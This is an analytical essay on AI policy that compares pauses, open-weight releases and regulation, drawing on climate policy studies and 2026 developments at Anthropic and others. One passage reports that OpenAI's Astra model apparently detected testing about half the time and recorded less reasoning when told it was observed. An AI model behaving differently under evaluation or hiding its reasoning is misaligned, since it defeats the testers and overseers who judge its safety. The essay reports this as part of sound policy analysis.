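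5. Implement the package.
6. Monitor the results and correct what has gone wrong.

In the second stage of this procedure, the designers still judge each measure in isolation to find the promising ones. In the third, they model the primary measures alone and then in combination. With three measures, there are three pairs to check. Checking pairs doesn't reveal an interaction among all three, but it is a sensible compromise, since Justen and colleagues doubt that any single model can capture every causal relationship. A further measure is worth adding if the benefit it adds to the package exceeds the cost it adds. In the first example, that means crediting A with 30 points, rather than 10 or 20, when B is already in the package.

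Some measures are included in a package mainly to make others acceptable. Drivers tend to oppose congestion charges, and Stockholm eased that opposition by improving public transport and spending some of the revenue on roads. But Fearnley, Longva and colleagues (2011), in *Best practices and recommendations on policy packaging*, warn that reserving road charges for new or better roads may be necessary to get a scheme adopted but tends to create new traffic in the long run. The measure that makes the charge politically possible can therefore undo part of its effect. A formula for V that covered only traffic would leave out how road spending affects the charge's chances of being adopted.

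Justen and colleagues compared their six-stage procedure with the European Union's 2011 White Paper on transport. The White Paper had objectives, targets and an inventory of measures, but it treated the recommended policies as separate interventions and gave no advice on how to combine them. Scott Wallsten's complaint that American officials make related decisions about AI separately could apply to governments in many fields. It is also uncertain whether the six-stage procedure would do better, because Justen and colleagues argue for it mostly from principle and have not tested it against less orderly ways of making policy.

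### Evidence from climate policy

The best evidence on how policies work in combination comes from climate policy. *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues, 2024) examined about 1,500 policies that 41 countries adopted or tightened between 1998 and 2022. Those countries produced 81% of the world's emissions in 2019. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, supplied the data and sorts the policies into 48 types.

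Researchers usually start with a known policy and estimate its effect, often with a method called difference-in-differences. They compare the change in the country that adopted the policy with the change in similar countries that didn't, using the latter to estimate roughly what would have happened anyway. Stechemesser and colleagues started with emissions instead. They used an algorithm to search for sudden, lasting drops in carbon dioxide emissions from each country's buildings, electricity, industry and transport, and found 69 after allowing for economic output, population, weather and national trends. They then looked for policies adopted or tightened within a two-year interval around each drop, and found at least one for 63 of them. The average drop was 19.4%.

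About 70% of the matched drops coincided with two or more policies. In Britain, the algorithm found drops in emissions from the electricity sector in 2015 and 2016. Earlier studies had given most of the credit to a minimum carbon price introduced in 2013, but Britain had also tightened air pollution standards, supported renewable energy in several ways and announced the end of coal power. A study of the carbon price alone could easily credit it with reductions that all these policies produced together.

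Most types of policy coincided with larger cuts when they were part of a mix. In buildings, bans and phase-outs (of fossil-fuel heating, for example) coincided with an average cut of 32% in a mix and 13% alone. Energy labels appeared only in mixes. Taxation, which here includes emissions trading as well as carbon and fuel taxes, was the only type that did about as well or better alone in every sector. One likely reason is that a ban or standard often applies only to new cars or appliances, and people may drive an efficient car more because it is cheaper to run. A fuel tax also affects old cars and discourages the extra driving.

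The 32% includes the effects of the other policies in the mix, so the gap between 32% and 13% doesn't measure an interaction. If those policies would have cut emissions by 19 percentage points without the ban, the two effects would add up to 32% and the interaction would be zero. To calculate the interaction, the researchers would also need to know what the other policies achieve without a ban. Countries that adopt several policies at once may also be more determined to cut emissions, or better at enforcing their laws. Stechemesser and colleagues call their evidence suggestive, and say they can't rule out that one policy dominates a mix or that another weakens it.

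The method also detects only large emissions cuts, of at least 4.5% to 13% depending on the sector. Mixes that did little never entered the comparison, so we can't use the study to estimate how often mixes fail. The method is especially likely to miss conflicts between policies, because emissions barely move when one policy undoes another. A sample of successes will therefore contain many mixes whose policies appear to reinforce each other and almost none that backfire, however common each kind really is.

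The results also don't transfer easily from one country to another. In developing economies, the researchers found no large cut in electricity emissions linked to carbon pricing, although it made up around 13% of the policies adopted or tightened there. They suggest that carbon pricing works less well without liberalized electricity markets. They also mention a theory that governments should begin with regulation and subsidies, which make green technology cheaper and give some businesses a reason to support it. If that theory is right, the same carbon tax might fail before those policies and succeed after them. The study is good evidence that popular measures such as bans often need to be combined with other policies, but much weaker evidence about which combination another country should adopt.

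### Why AI policy has no comparable data

Nobody could yet repeat this study for AI. Stechemesser and colleagues had one outcome, tonnes of carbon dioxide, that countries had measured in much the same way for two decades. The harms people fear from AI include fraud, cyberattacks and human extinction, and there is no agreed way to add them up. Extinction has never happened, so researchers can't compare countries to see whether a policy made it less likely. Counting reported incidents would help with the other harms, but a law that made companies report them could raise the count even while it made AI safer.

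Another problem is that governments have written most of their rules for frontier models since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and some, such as the audit law in Illinois, are just beginning. The models also change so fast that an estimate of a testing rule's effect on one generation may not apply to the next.

The hardest problem to fix may be the lack of a control group. A German ban on oil heating mostly affects German buildings, so researchers can compare them with buildings elsewhere. But an American pause would change which models people use in Germany, and anyone in either country can download Chinese open weights. Strict rules for frontier developers also tend to cover the same few companies, leaving hardly any similar companies to compare them with. Claims about how AI measures interact therefore have to rest mostly on reasoning about mechanisms, which requires a lot of judgment.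 Lipsey thought such judgment was unavoidable even in economics.

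## Can "pause" and "openness" be broken into smaller choices?

Working out how two measures interact requires knowing what each one does, and the words "pause" and "openness" are too vague for that. People use "pause" to mean both a worldwide ban on progress toward AGI and a delay of a few weeks at one company. A developer can call a model open after publishing its weights while keeping its training data secret.

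### Shah's ladder

In 2023 the safety researcher Rohin Shah compared five policies for the pace of AI development. From the fastest to the strictest, they are:

1. **Full speed.** Developers scale up as fast as they can, test for safety only where testing doesn't slow them down, and release models openly so that outsiders can help.
2. **Iterative deployment.** Developers release systems, watch for harm and design fixes. They keep the ability to roll back a release that goes badly.
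3. **Conditional pause.** Standardized tests, with a margin for error, decide when developers must stop. They may continue when they have good evidence that the harm won't happen.
4. **Unconditional temporary pause.** Nobody may train a model above a fixed limit, such as "more powerful than GPT-4," whatever the tests show. Regulators lower the limit over time, because causing a catastrophe takes fewer resources each year. The pause ends when another system of rules replaces it or somebody breaks the law.
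5. **Unconditional permanent pause.** Governments ban all progress toward AGI, including new training methods, better chips and even the study of how existing models behave.

Shah's preferences didn't follow the order of the ladder. He thought iterative deployment better than full speed, and a conditional pause much better than either. But he considered an unconditional temporary pause clearly worse than a conditional one, and possibly worse than iterative deployment. A permanent ban might have been the best of all, provided that it didn't depend on extreme surveillance, but he set it aside as unrealistic. Asking Shah how strongly he favors "pausing" would therefore produce a useless answer. (Even his ladder bundles some choices together. Its first step includes open release, although a developer could just as well race in secret.)

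For example, Shah suggested testing whether a system can copy itself and keep running without human help. Its developer might have to pause once the system could do 80% of the necessary subtasks with 80% reliability.

His main argument for waiting until then was that a later pause would give safety researchers more powerful models to study, and they learn more from those than from weak ones. The pause might also last longer, because clearer evidence of danger should make people more willing to stop. In the meantime, developers and regulators would see how people actually misuse AI. A conditional pause should also be easier to pass, because most people accept that nobody should build a very dangerous system, and no company would have to give up anything it was already doing.

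Shah took seriously the objections that progress might be unusually fast once a pause ended and that less careful developers might use the time to catch up. He thought both problems would be milder with a conditional pause, and less bad than carrying on with a model that looked very dangerous.

He also granted that the unconditional pause has some advantages. It is easier to explain, which he called a big advantage because a public campaign can get across only about five words. It is easier to implement correctly, though he thought this mattered little because governments routinely enforce much more complicated rules. It is harder to game, which he thought might matter a great deal in the long run. It also carries less risk of missing the moment when models become dangerous.

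Shah responded to the last point by proposing a strict condition, such as a pause once a system passes ten of the tests for self-copying. That would make a miss unlikely, but the pause would start sooner, and researchers would lose some of the time with powerful models that made the conditional version attractive. The two kinds of pause therefore become more alike as the condition gets stricter.

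AI companies have since adopted a looser form of the conditional approach, called if-then commitments, in which they promise certain precautions if a model reaches a given capability. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, concedes that these commitments are often vague and poorly justified, and that companies label them as exploratory. He defends them as first versions that companies can improve with practice, because mature research on AI risk could easily take decades. He would rather critics ask how often a company revises its commitments and whether it resolves the questions it has left open. Starting with vague terms is reasonable for a voluntary promise, but vagueness would be a serious weakness in a legal rule for stopping development, since nobody could be sure when the rule applied.

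### The delays of 2026

Anthropic's recent measures and those Dario Amodei wants Congress to adopt are easier to compare if we ask what starts each one, what it stops and what ends it.

| Measure | What starts it | What it stops | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's delay of pretraining | A decision by Anthropic | The initial training of its next model, for at least six weeks | Anthropic's satisfaction with its safety and security work |
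| Anthropic's 14-day wait | The completion of a model that advances the frontier | Use of that model to make future models more capable | The passage of 14 days |
| Amodei's proposed legal wait | The completion of a frontier model at any company | The same use | The passage of 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency extends it |
| Amodei's proposed block | A model's reaching a capability threshold without matching safety improvements | Training or deployment | Matching improvements in safety and security |

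Only the proposed block is a conditional pause in Shah's sense. The pretraining delay is partly conditional, because no test result or incident triggered it, but Anthropic will extend it if the company isn't satisfied with the safety work by January. That delay applies to only one company and one model. Anthropic has also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, which delays customers' access but not necessarily research.

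The two waiting periods don't fit well on the ladder. They start whenever a company finishes a sufficiently advanced model, whether or not anyone has found it dangerous, and the company can still train other models while they last. They most resemble iterative deployment with a compulsory gap between rounds. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a "qualified agency" would have the power to extend the legal wait. This could make that wait more like a conditional pause if the agency needed evidence of danger to extend it.

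Both waits are meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their own successors. Noah Smith published Institute for Progress' *Should we pace AI self improvement* on his blog, Noahpinion. In his introduction, he wrote that whether to curb recursive self-improvement was the biggest question in the debate over "pacing," the current word for deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities. Amodei distinguishes pacing from a halt. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants companies to keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, with outside evaluators confirming that they have.

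The length of the wait matters a lot. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22 and Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 48 days later. If new models keep coming out at about that rate, a 14-day wait would leave each one roughly a month to help with its successor before the successor's release. With a 60-day wait, the successor would come out first. Release dates are only a rough guide to when a company finishes training, but they suggest that the longer wait could stop each model from helping to build the next, while the shorter one would only delay that help.

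We have a little evidence of what the pretraining delay has achieved. Amodei said it let Anthropic move people into security work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. We don't know how serious these issues were, or how many the company would have fixed anyway. In September, Amodei had written that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it allowed "even an extra year or two" for work on alignment. Nearly nine six-week delays would add up to one year.

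Someone could sensibly support the 14-day wait as an experiment that imposes little burden, reject the 60-day wait as too burdensome, and have no opinion on a worldwide halt. A poll question about whether they favor a pause would capture none of these distinctions.

### Eight things that can be open or closed

"Openness" covers even more choices. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) trace the open-or-closed view of AI to open-source software. A program's openness depended mostly on one part, its source code. Anyone with the code and a license to change it could do nearly everything the original developer could. An AI system has many more parts, and different companies often control them.

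The taxonomy in *Untangling AI Openness* has eight components. For each one, the table gives examples from near each end of the range, and a benefit and a drawback of opening it.

| Component | Mostly closed | Mostly open | Possible benefit | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power, including electricity | Chips that one company owns and rents out | Public computing that anyone can use | Outsiders can test large models | Hostile states can train them |
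| Data | Private medical records | Common Crawl, a public archive of the web | Researchers can find illegal or biased material | Private or copyrighted material spreads |
| Source code | Secret code | Code that anyone may reuse | Others can check and repeat the work | Foreign rivals save time |
| Weights | Access only through the developer's service | Weights that anyone may download and modify | Small companies can build on the model | Nobody can recall a dangerous model |
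| System prompts (standing instructions to a model) | Hidden instructions | Published instructions | Users can see what shapes the answers | People can look for ways around them |
| Controls and records | Private filters and logs | Published tests and logs | Investigators can trace a failure | Attackers learn the weak points |
| Applications | One company's chat service | Software that anyone can run and change | Others can add their own safeguards | Attackers can learn to bypass filters |
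| People | Workers bound by noncompete agreements | Experts who can move and publish freely | Knowledge spreads | Standards may slip if the field grows too fast |

Most components also have options between fully open and fully closed. Meta lets people download its Llama models, for example, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users need a special license. OpenAI has given selected institutes, such as Britain's AI Safety Institute, controlled access to its models.

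Nobel and colleagues judge each choice against four goals: safety, innovation, democratic control and national security. They conclude that openness is neither good nor bad in itself. Publishing the tests behind a fraud detector, for instance, improves safety by helping regulators check it but harms safety by helping criminals evade it. Publishing weights helps start-ups compete with large companies but may also help a hostile government catch up.

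This breakdown is useful because people often want openness for reasons that apply to only some of its components. *Untangling AI Openness* gives the example of a self-driving car that hits a woman in a wheelchair at night. Investigators would want to know whether the training data included enough people like her, and whether the car's logs recorded her as a person or a shadow. They could learn much of this without the developer releasing the model's weights. Someone who cares mainly about accountability could therefore want open logs and closed weights, while someone who wants cheap tools for start-ups could want the reverse.

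### What DeepSeek opened

An appendix to *Untangling AI Openness* rates ten models on seven items. One of the models is R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which people commonly call open. The ratings for Meta's Llama 4 and Anthropic's Claude 4 are included for comparison. Inference means running a model after training, and a permissive license allows almost any use.

| Item | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 4 | Claude 4 |
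|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Private | Private | Private |
| Training code | Private | Private | Private |
| Training hardware | Disclosed | Disclosed | Private |
| Inference code | Public, permissive license | Public, permissive license | Private |
| Inference hardware | Public | Public | Private |
| Weights | Public, permissive license | Public, restricted license | Private |
| Operational records | Private | Private | Private |

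R1 does well on innovation. A start-up can download it, adapt it to its business, sell the result and use R1's outputs to train another model. It also improves access, since a team in Nairobi or São Paulo can adjust it for local needs without a billion-dollar training budget.

R1 does worse on safety. It has the usual risks of open weights, and although researchers can study its behavior, they can't inspect its training data or reproduce its training. Its effect on national security depends on the nation. A strong Chinese model that anyone can use may spread Chinese influence and weaken America's lead.

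DeepSeek therefore released the component that is hardest to take back and kept private much of what an auditor would want to see. Nobel and colleagues suggest that American liability law encourages this combination. Developers who release weights "as is" can argue that they no longer control what happens to the weights, while those who publish logs and safety tests may be giving evidence to people who sue them. A government that promoted "openness" without distinguishing between components could get more downloadable models without improving accountability.

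The ratings are less detailed than the taxonomy. They split computing power and code into training and inference, but leave out system prompts, applications and people. Claude 4 is rated private on all seven items, even though Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompts, which OpenAI and Google do not do for their main models. None of the ten models has public operational records, so that item does not distinguish between them.

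The components also affect one another, which is a more serious difficulty. Open weights are little use to a start-up that can't get the chips to run them, and an open application that relies on a closed model inherits that model's restrictions. Nobel and colleagues call this a permutation problem and admit that policymakers can't reliably predict some of the effects. Eight yes-or-no choices produce 255 effects and interactions. Breaking openness into components therefore makes each choice clearer but gives an analyst many more interactions to consider. Nobel and colleagues recommend humility and frequent revision. This is sensible advice, but it helps less with weights because a government can't reverse their release.

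### Do finer questions settle the argument?

In April 2024, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, invited experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to a meeting in Italy. Eighteen participants signed the resulting paper, *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), which declared that it was "no longer accurate or productive" to treat the release of weights as a fight between supporters and opponents of openness.

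The group agreed on seven points. Its members expected open and closed models to continue to exist, and thought both had legitimate uses. They described openness as a "multifaceted spectrum" that includes more than the release of weights. They agreed that releasing weights tends to increase both a model's benefits and its harms, and that a developer should compare what people could do with the model to what they could already do without it. They also knew of no compelling evidence that a major AI company had released an open model that it clearly shouldn't have.

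This was progress because it ruled out both a general ban and a general right to release anything, but it left open the hardest question, which was where to draw the line. Bateman and colleagues accepted that some future models might be too dangerous to release openly, and wrote that the debate was now about "how to draw practical lines in specific cases." The first of their seventeen open questions was how much releasing the weights affects a model's benefits and harms. Nobel and colleagues, who cite the Carnegie paper, describe the components in much more detail but don't draw the line either.

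Two years later, Kimi K3 came close to the best American models, and the argument over open weights started again. The Carnegie group had agreed about the models of 2024 but postponed the disagreement about stronger ones. Some of that disagreement may be permanent. Bateman and colleagues noted that decisions to release a model depend partly on how much uncertainty people will accept, and people who agree on all the facts can still differ about that.

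Narrower questions worked better in an exchange that followed Shah's proposal. An advocate of a treaty replied that governments had to begin negotiating at once because negotiations take years, and that he had only proposed a pause starting in two years. He was happy to make it conditional, but he expected AI to set off the remaining alarms in less than two years, in which case Shah's pause might start before his own. The argument had shifted from whether a pause should be conditional to how soon dangerous capabilities would arrive, a question that evidence can help answer.

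Amodei's position is harder to pin down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives three reasons for opposing a pause: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. This is a good question because such a pause would remove only the first objection. If Amodei said yes, he and many supporters of a pause would disagree mainly about whether other countries could be trusted to join. If he said no, they would disagree about how safe AI is and how much its benefits are worth.

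Scientific American reported in 2026 that Anthropic had suggested a global mechanism for a coordinated slowdown or pause, loosely modeled on nuclear arms control, in which the leading labs would take part and credibly show that they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the call was genuine and thought Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted to keep going at full speed. A more detailed proposal can clarify what a coordinated pause would require, but it can't show whether the people proposing it want one.

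### The case for simple demands

Detailed proposals are also hard to campaign for. Shah expected that a public campaign would end up demanding an unconditional pause, because the conditional version was too complicated to get across to the public. He recognized that campaigners could make a simple demand while others used the pressure to negotiate something better. But he thought this worked only when the right policy was fairly clear, and he didn't think it was clear for AI. He also feared that public pressure would lead companies to choose safety work for how it looked rather than how much it helped.

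The more conditions and exemptions a measure has, the more ways there are to satisfy its wording without serving its purpose. Anthropic's recent measures have some of this weakness. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date for pretraining and that Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough. The post accepts that the delay probably happened, since Anthropic also disclosed it to investors in October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Its stronger complaint is about the 14-day wait, which exempts safety research and lets Anthropic decide which research counts as safety and which as capabilities. Work on making a model more reliable can easily be both, so the company has a lot of discretion.

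Mowshowitz has a similar worry about the risk reports that Amodei wants the law to require. He doesn't know how to specify a report that a determined company couldn't game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept another as its own policy.

Simple words can be easy to game too. Nobel and colleagues describe "openwashing," in which a company earns a reputation for openness by releasing weights while withholding the data, code or records. They report that the European Union's AI Act gives some models favorable treatment for having open weights, without requiring their developers to disclose training data or fine-tuning methods. Openwashing is possible because "open" is vague. "Publish the weights" is just as short, but anyone can check whether a developer has done it.

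Pauses can also be broken into smaller choices. "Train nothing above this limit" is a clearer demand than "slow down," and regulators who can measure computing power can check it without deciding what counts as safety research. But Shah assumed that the resources needed to cause a catastrophe fall by half an order of magnitude a year, so regulators would have to cut the limit tenfold every two years to keep up. A limit set in 2023 would by now be less than a thirtieth of its original level. Each cut would cover more developers and give them another chance to lobby for an exemption.

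## How do pauses, open weights and regulation change one another's effects?

Nobody has measured how pauses, open weights and regulation interact, so the case for each interaction rests on a mechanism and some indirect evidence. Restricting open weights is the opposite of allowing them, so if allowing them weakens a pause, restricting them strengthens it by the same amount.

### How open weights weaken a pause

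A pause delays only the developers who obey it. If recent weights are public, everyone else can continue from a trained model close to the frontier without paying for its initial training. They can retrain it, and they can use it to write code and run experiments for a better one. A pause therefore gains less time than it would if those weights were closed.

How much less depends partly on how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by taking an open model's score on a broad index of abilities and finding the first day a publicly available closed model matched it. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, the model was 64 days behind. It still led the open models on December 3, when the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177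 days behind. Earlier releases show no obvious trend, with lags of 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

Estimates of open-weight models' lag in hacking alone are longer. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives six to seven months for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

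The real lag may be longer, because Raschka can only compare open models with closed models that the public can use, and companies sometimes have better ones in private. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from February to June.

Suppose every closed developer stopped today, with open models 93 days behind. If outsiders improved an open model as fast as the frontier had been moving, they would catch up in 93 days. After a one-year pause, they would be about nine months of normal progress ahead of the companies that had stopped. At a third of that speed, they would catch up in 279 days and end the year only about a month of normal progress ahead.

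The slower speed seems more likely, although nobody knows by how much. Few outsiders have enough chips to train a frontier model. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months, because the United States has tightened its rules on Chinese companies renting chips elsewhere in Asia and American companies have made distillation harder. The lag is partly a result of other policies, and a government that wanted a pause to last could try to lengthen the lag.

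If distillation explains the progress of open developers, a pause at the frontier would slow them too, because they would run out of better outputs to copy as they caught up. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the American government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic. Several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress.

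Open weights might weaken a worldwide pause more than an American one. A pause by American companies alone would be much less effective anyway, because Chinese companies such as Moonshot would carry on. Moonshot has Kimi's weights whether or not it publishes them, so publication would mainly help smaller groups to carry on too. If Chinese companies also paused, published weights would be the main head start left to anyone who broke the rules.

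If a pause starts later, at a higher capability threshold, a rogue developer needs less time to get from there to something dangerous. *AI breakout time*, a post on LessWrong, points out that today's models speed up work on their successors, so the last steps toward dangerous capabilities should take less time than the earlier ones. This counts against Rohin Shah's preference for a late, conditional pause. Shah wanted researchers to have more powerful models to study, but with open weights everyone else would have models nearly as powerful.

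The closest thing to a test came in 2026, when Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview without pausing development. Anthropic judged it the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and gave access to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that an open model with similar abilities, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, arrived within five months. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but the US government's testing center also found GLM-5.3 highly capable. The episode suggests that restraint by one company gives defenders a head start of months rather than years. Because Zhipu trained its own model, open weights explain how widely the ability spread more than how soon it arrived.

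Open weights could also make a pause more useful. A pause is partly meant to give safety researchers time, and researchers outside the big companies could do more with that time if they had a powerful model's weights to study. Even a year-old model would probably give them plenty to work on, and it would be much less help than the latest one to anyone trying to overtake the leading developers.

### Would compulsory open release slow the frontier?

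Jake Gold, an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, thinks more openness would serve the same purpose as a pause. In *An open letter to Dario*, Gold (2026) asks Dario Amodei to call for a law requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. Models kept for internal use or research would be exempt.

Gold mainly argues that the alternatives to a duty to publish weights would fail. Legislators would need the big labs' help to write rules on evaluators or computing power, because nobody else understands the details. They would then add another rule after each incident. Only large companies could afford the lawyers, so regulation would protect the leaders from smaller rivals instead of slowing them down. Gold considers a duty to publish weights too simple to game.

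Gold says the law would slow AI and demand "real sacrifice" from Anthropic, but doesn't explain how it would slow AI. The most plausible mechanism is lost revenue. A company recovers the cost of training a model by charging customers more than it costs to run. If the weights were public, any business with enough chips could offer the same model for less. Prices would fall toward the cost of running the model, and investors would have less reason to pay for training the next one.

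There is some evidence that publishing weights reduces AI companies' revenue. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a fear that good, cheap open models will turn AI into a commodity, which it says would be disastrous for the leading labs' profit margins. It also reports that Fireworks, a company that hosts models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March. Competitors that could run a newly published model therefore already exist. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says Chinese companies won users around the world by publishing their weights, but lost revenue by doing so.

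But Chinese companies that release open models have also kept building new ones. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* notes that Moonshot can keep selling subscriptions and access to Kimi K3 after other companies start to host it. A company that lacks the chips to serve every customer can also gain influence through open release. Within months of K3, Moonshot released a better open model. This is evidence against a strong version of Gold's claim, but Moonshot is following other companies and may be able to build its models more cheaply than they can. Nobody has yet tried to fund frontier development while releasing every model openly.

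If the law did slow frontier progress by a quarter, it would also remove the 93-day lag, because everyone could download the best public model on the day of its release. At first, outsiders would have better models than without the law. The slowdown would take 372 days to cancel out this gain (93 divided by one quarter), or about two and a half years if the law slowed progress by only a tenth. These figures assume that the lag would otherwise have stayed the same, but Gold's law could easily speed up access to dangerous models before it began to delay it.

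The exemption for internal models is another problem. A company could use its best model for AI research or to write software for sale, and publish only a weaker one. It might also offer the best model to a few approved customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and argue that this wasn't an offer to the public. The feedback that worries Amodei most, in which AI models help to build their successors, happens inside companies. Lower revenue would also leave less money for that research, but it would give companies a stronger reason to keep their best work private.

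Gold's law would combine badly with a pause. The two would be partly redundant, because a pause already stops the training that lower profits would discourage. They would also conflict, because anyone who ignored the pause could start from the best public model instead of one three months older. Lost revenue could plausibly discourage training, but that effect is much less certain than the help open weights would give to anyone who ignored the pause.

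### How regulation helps a pause

A conditional pause needs somebody with enough information to notice that a model has become dangerous, check that its developer has stopped, and decide when work can resume. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal for frontier developers, would have them test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain work, and the other developers learn of the result and pause related work. They resume only after somebody has analyzed the danger and put adequate precautions in place.

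A rule that pauses dangerous models works better if the law also requires tests and incident reports. Otherwise, a company might not look for the danger, or might keep a bad test result to itself. Those requirements would also be more useful if the government could stop development, since it could then act on a report that a model is dangerous.

Amodei's proposed law would combine the two. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, companies would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would check the company's safeguards, and regulators could block training or release. These evaluators could have confirmed, for example, when Anthropic had planned to start pretraining its next model and whether it waited.

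This depends on good access and good tests, and both have problems. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in but have not given them all of the promised "employee-like access", partly to protect trade secrets.

OpenAI ran into the problem with tests while preparing its Astra model. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), OpenAI found that Astra was extremely good at hacking, and paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and test further. The testers then found that Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when they told it that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it.

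That decision might have been reasonable, but there was no rule for what should follow an inconclusive test. A law could require a developer to wait until it showed that its model was safe, or let it go ahead until somebody showed that the model was dangerous. The same inconclusive result would start a pause under the first law but not the second, so the wording may matter as much as the quality of the tests. A pause that begins with a bad result also gives companies a reason to test less thoroughly, which is an argument for using outside testers.

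Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports mandatory tests and evaluators but expects arguments over whether a particular model is safe enough. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, would rather slow frontier AI development by capping the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Inspectors could check such a cap without first settling whether a model is safe.

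A pause can also make testing duties redundant. If a treaty bans all training above a limit, there will be no new models above it to test. Regulators would still need to monitor chips, but rules for releasing new frontier models would have little effect. Regulation and a pause reinforce each other strongly when the pause is conditional.

### What happens when one company waits

Regulation can also make a pause more effective by applying it to rivals. Suppose one company will build a dangerous model in ten months and its closest competitor will build one in twelve. If only the leader pauses for six months, the competitor will build the first dangerous model, and it will arrive only two months later than it would have without the pause. If a law makes both companies pause for six months, it will arrive six months later. A six-week pause by the leader would delay it by six weeks with or without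 the law, because the leader would still finish before the competitor.

Mathur reports Amodei's view that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind. If so, a pause by a single company can delay AI development by at most a few months, and a pause required by American law can delay it by perhaps six to twelve. A longer delay requires China's cooperation or some way of slowing its developers.

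This assumes that rivals carry on as before, but they may react. 80,000 Hours describes a 2025 change to OpenAI's safety framework, under which the company might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. One careless company could then lower the standard for others. Amodei thinks that good practices spread too, in what he calls a "Race to the Top," because companies compete for employees who care about safety. Some evidence supports this. Gold mentions that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took only hours to match Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than giving up its lead, so we can't infer from this whether rivals would copy a long delay.

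Lifland estimates that Anthropic's own delay of at least six weeks will postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the AI Futures Project's model probably underestimates this effect slightly. The estimate's main assumption is that Anthropic's other research continues, so its researchers can keep improving their methods and existing models.

The same group gives larger estimates for the two waiting periods, Anthropic's 14 days and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

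| Measure | Assumption | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Applies throughout the period when AI rapidly speeds up AI research | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

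A repeated two-week wait delays AI by more than a single six-week wait, because it slows each round of improvement. The estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland calls the assumptions about the longer wait generous. The estimates also cover only delay, but Anthropic's security work, which included setting up more secure computers for its most sensitive models, might reduce the danger even if the next model arrives almost on schedule.

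Lifland and Amodei draw different conclusions about how much regulation a pause needs. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China is determined to race, he thinks the United States should resume as slowly as it can without losing. Amodei also wants to work with China, but seems to think careful companies and good domestic rules can achieve most of the reduction in risk. They disagree largely about how long it will take to make AI safe, and better evaluators won't resolve that.

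### Regulating a model that nobody can recall

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it can get a model withdrawn when the model runs on its developer's computers. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reports that Anthropic received an export-control order at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, requiring it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including its own employees. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone the same day, presumably because it couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality.

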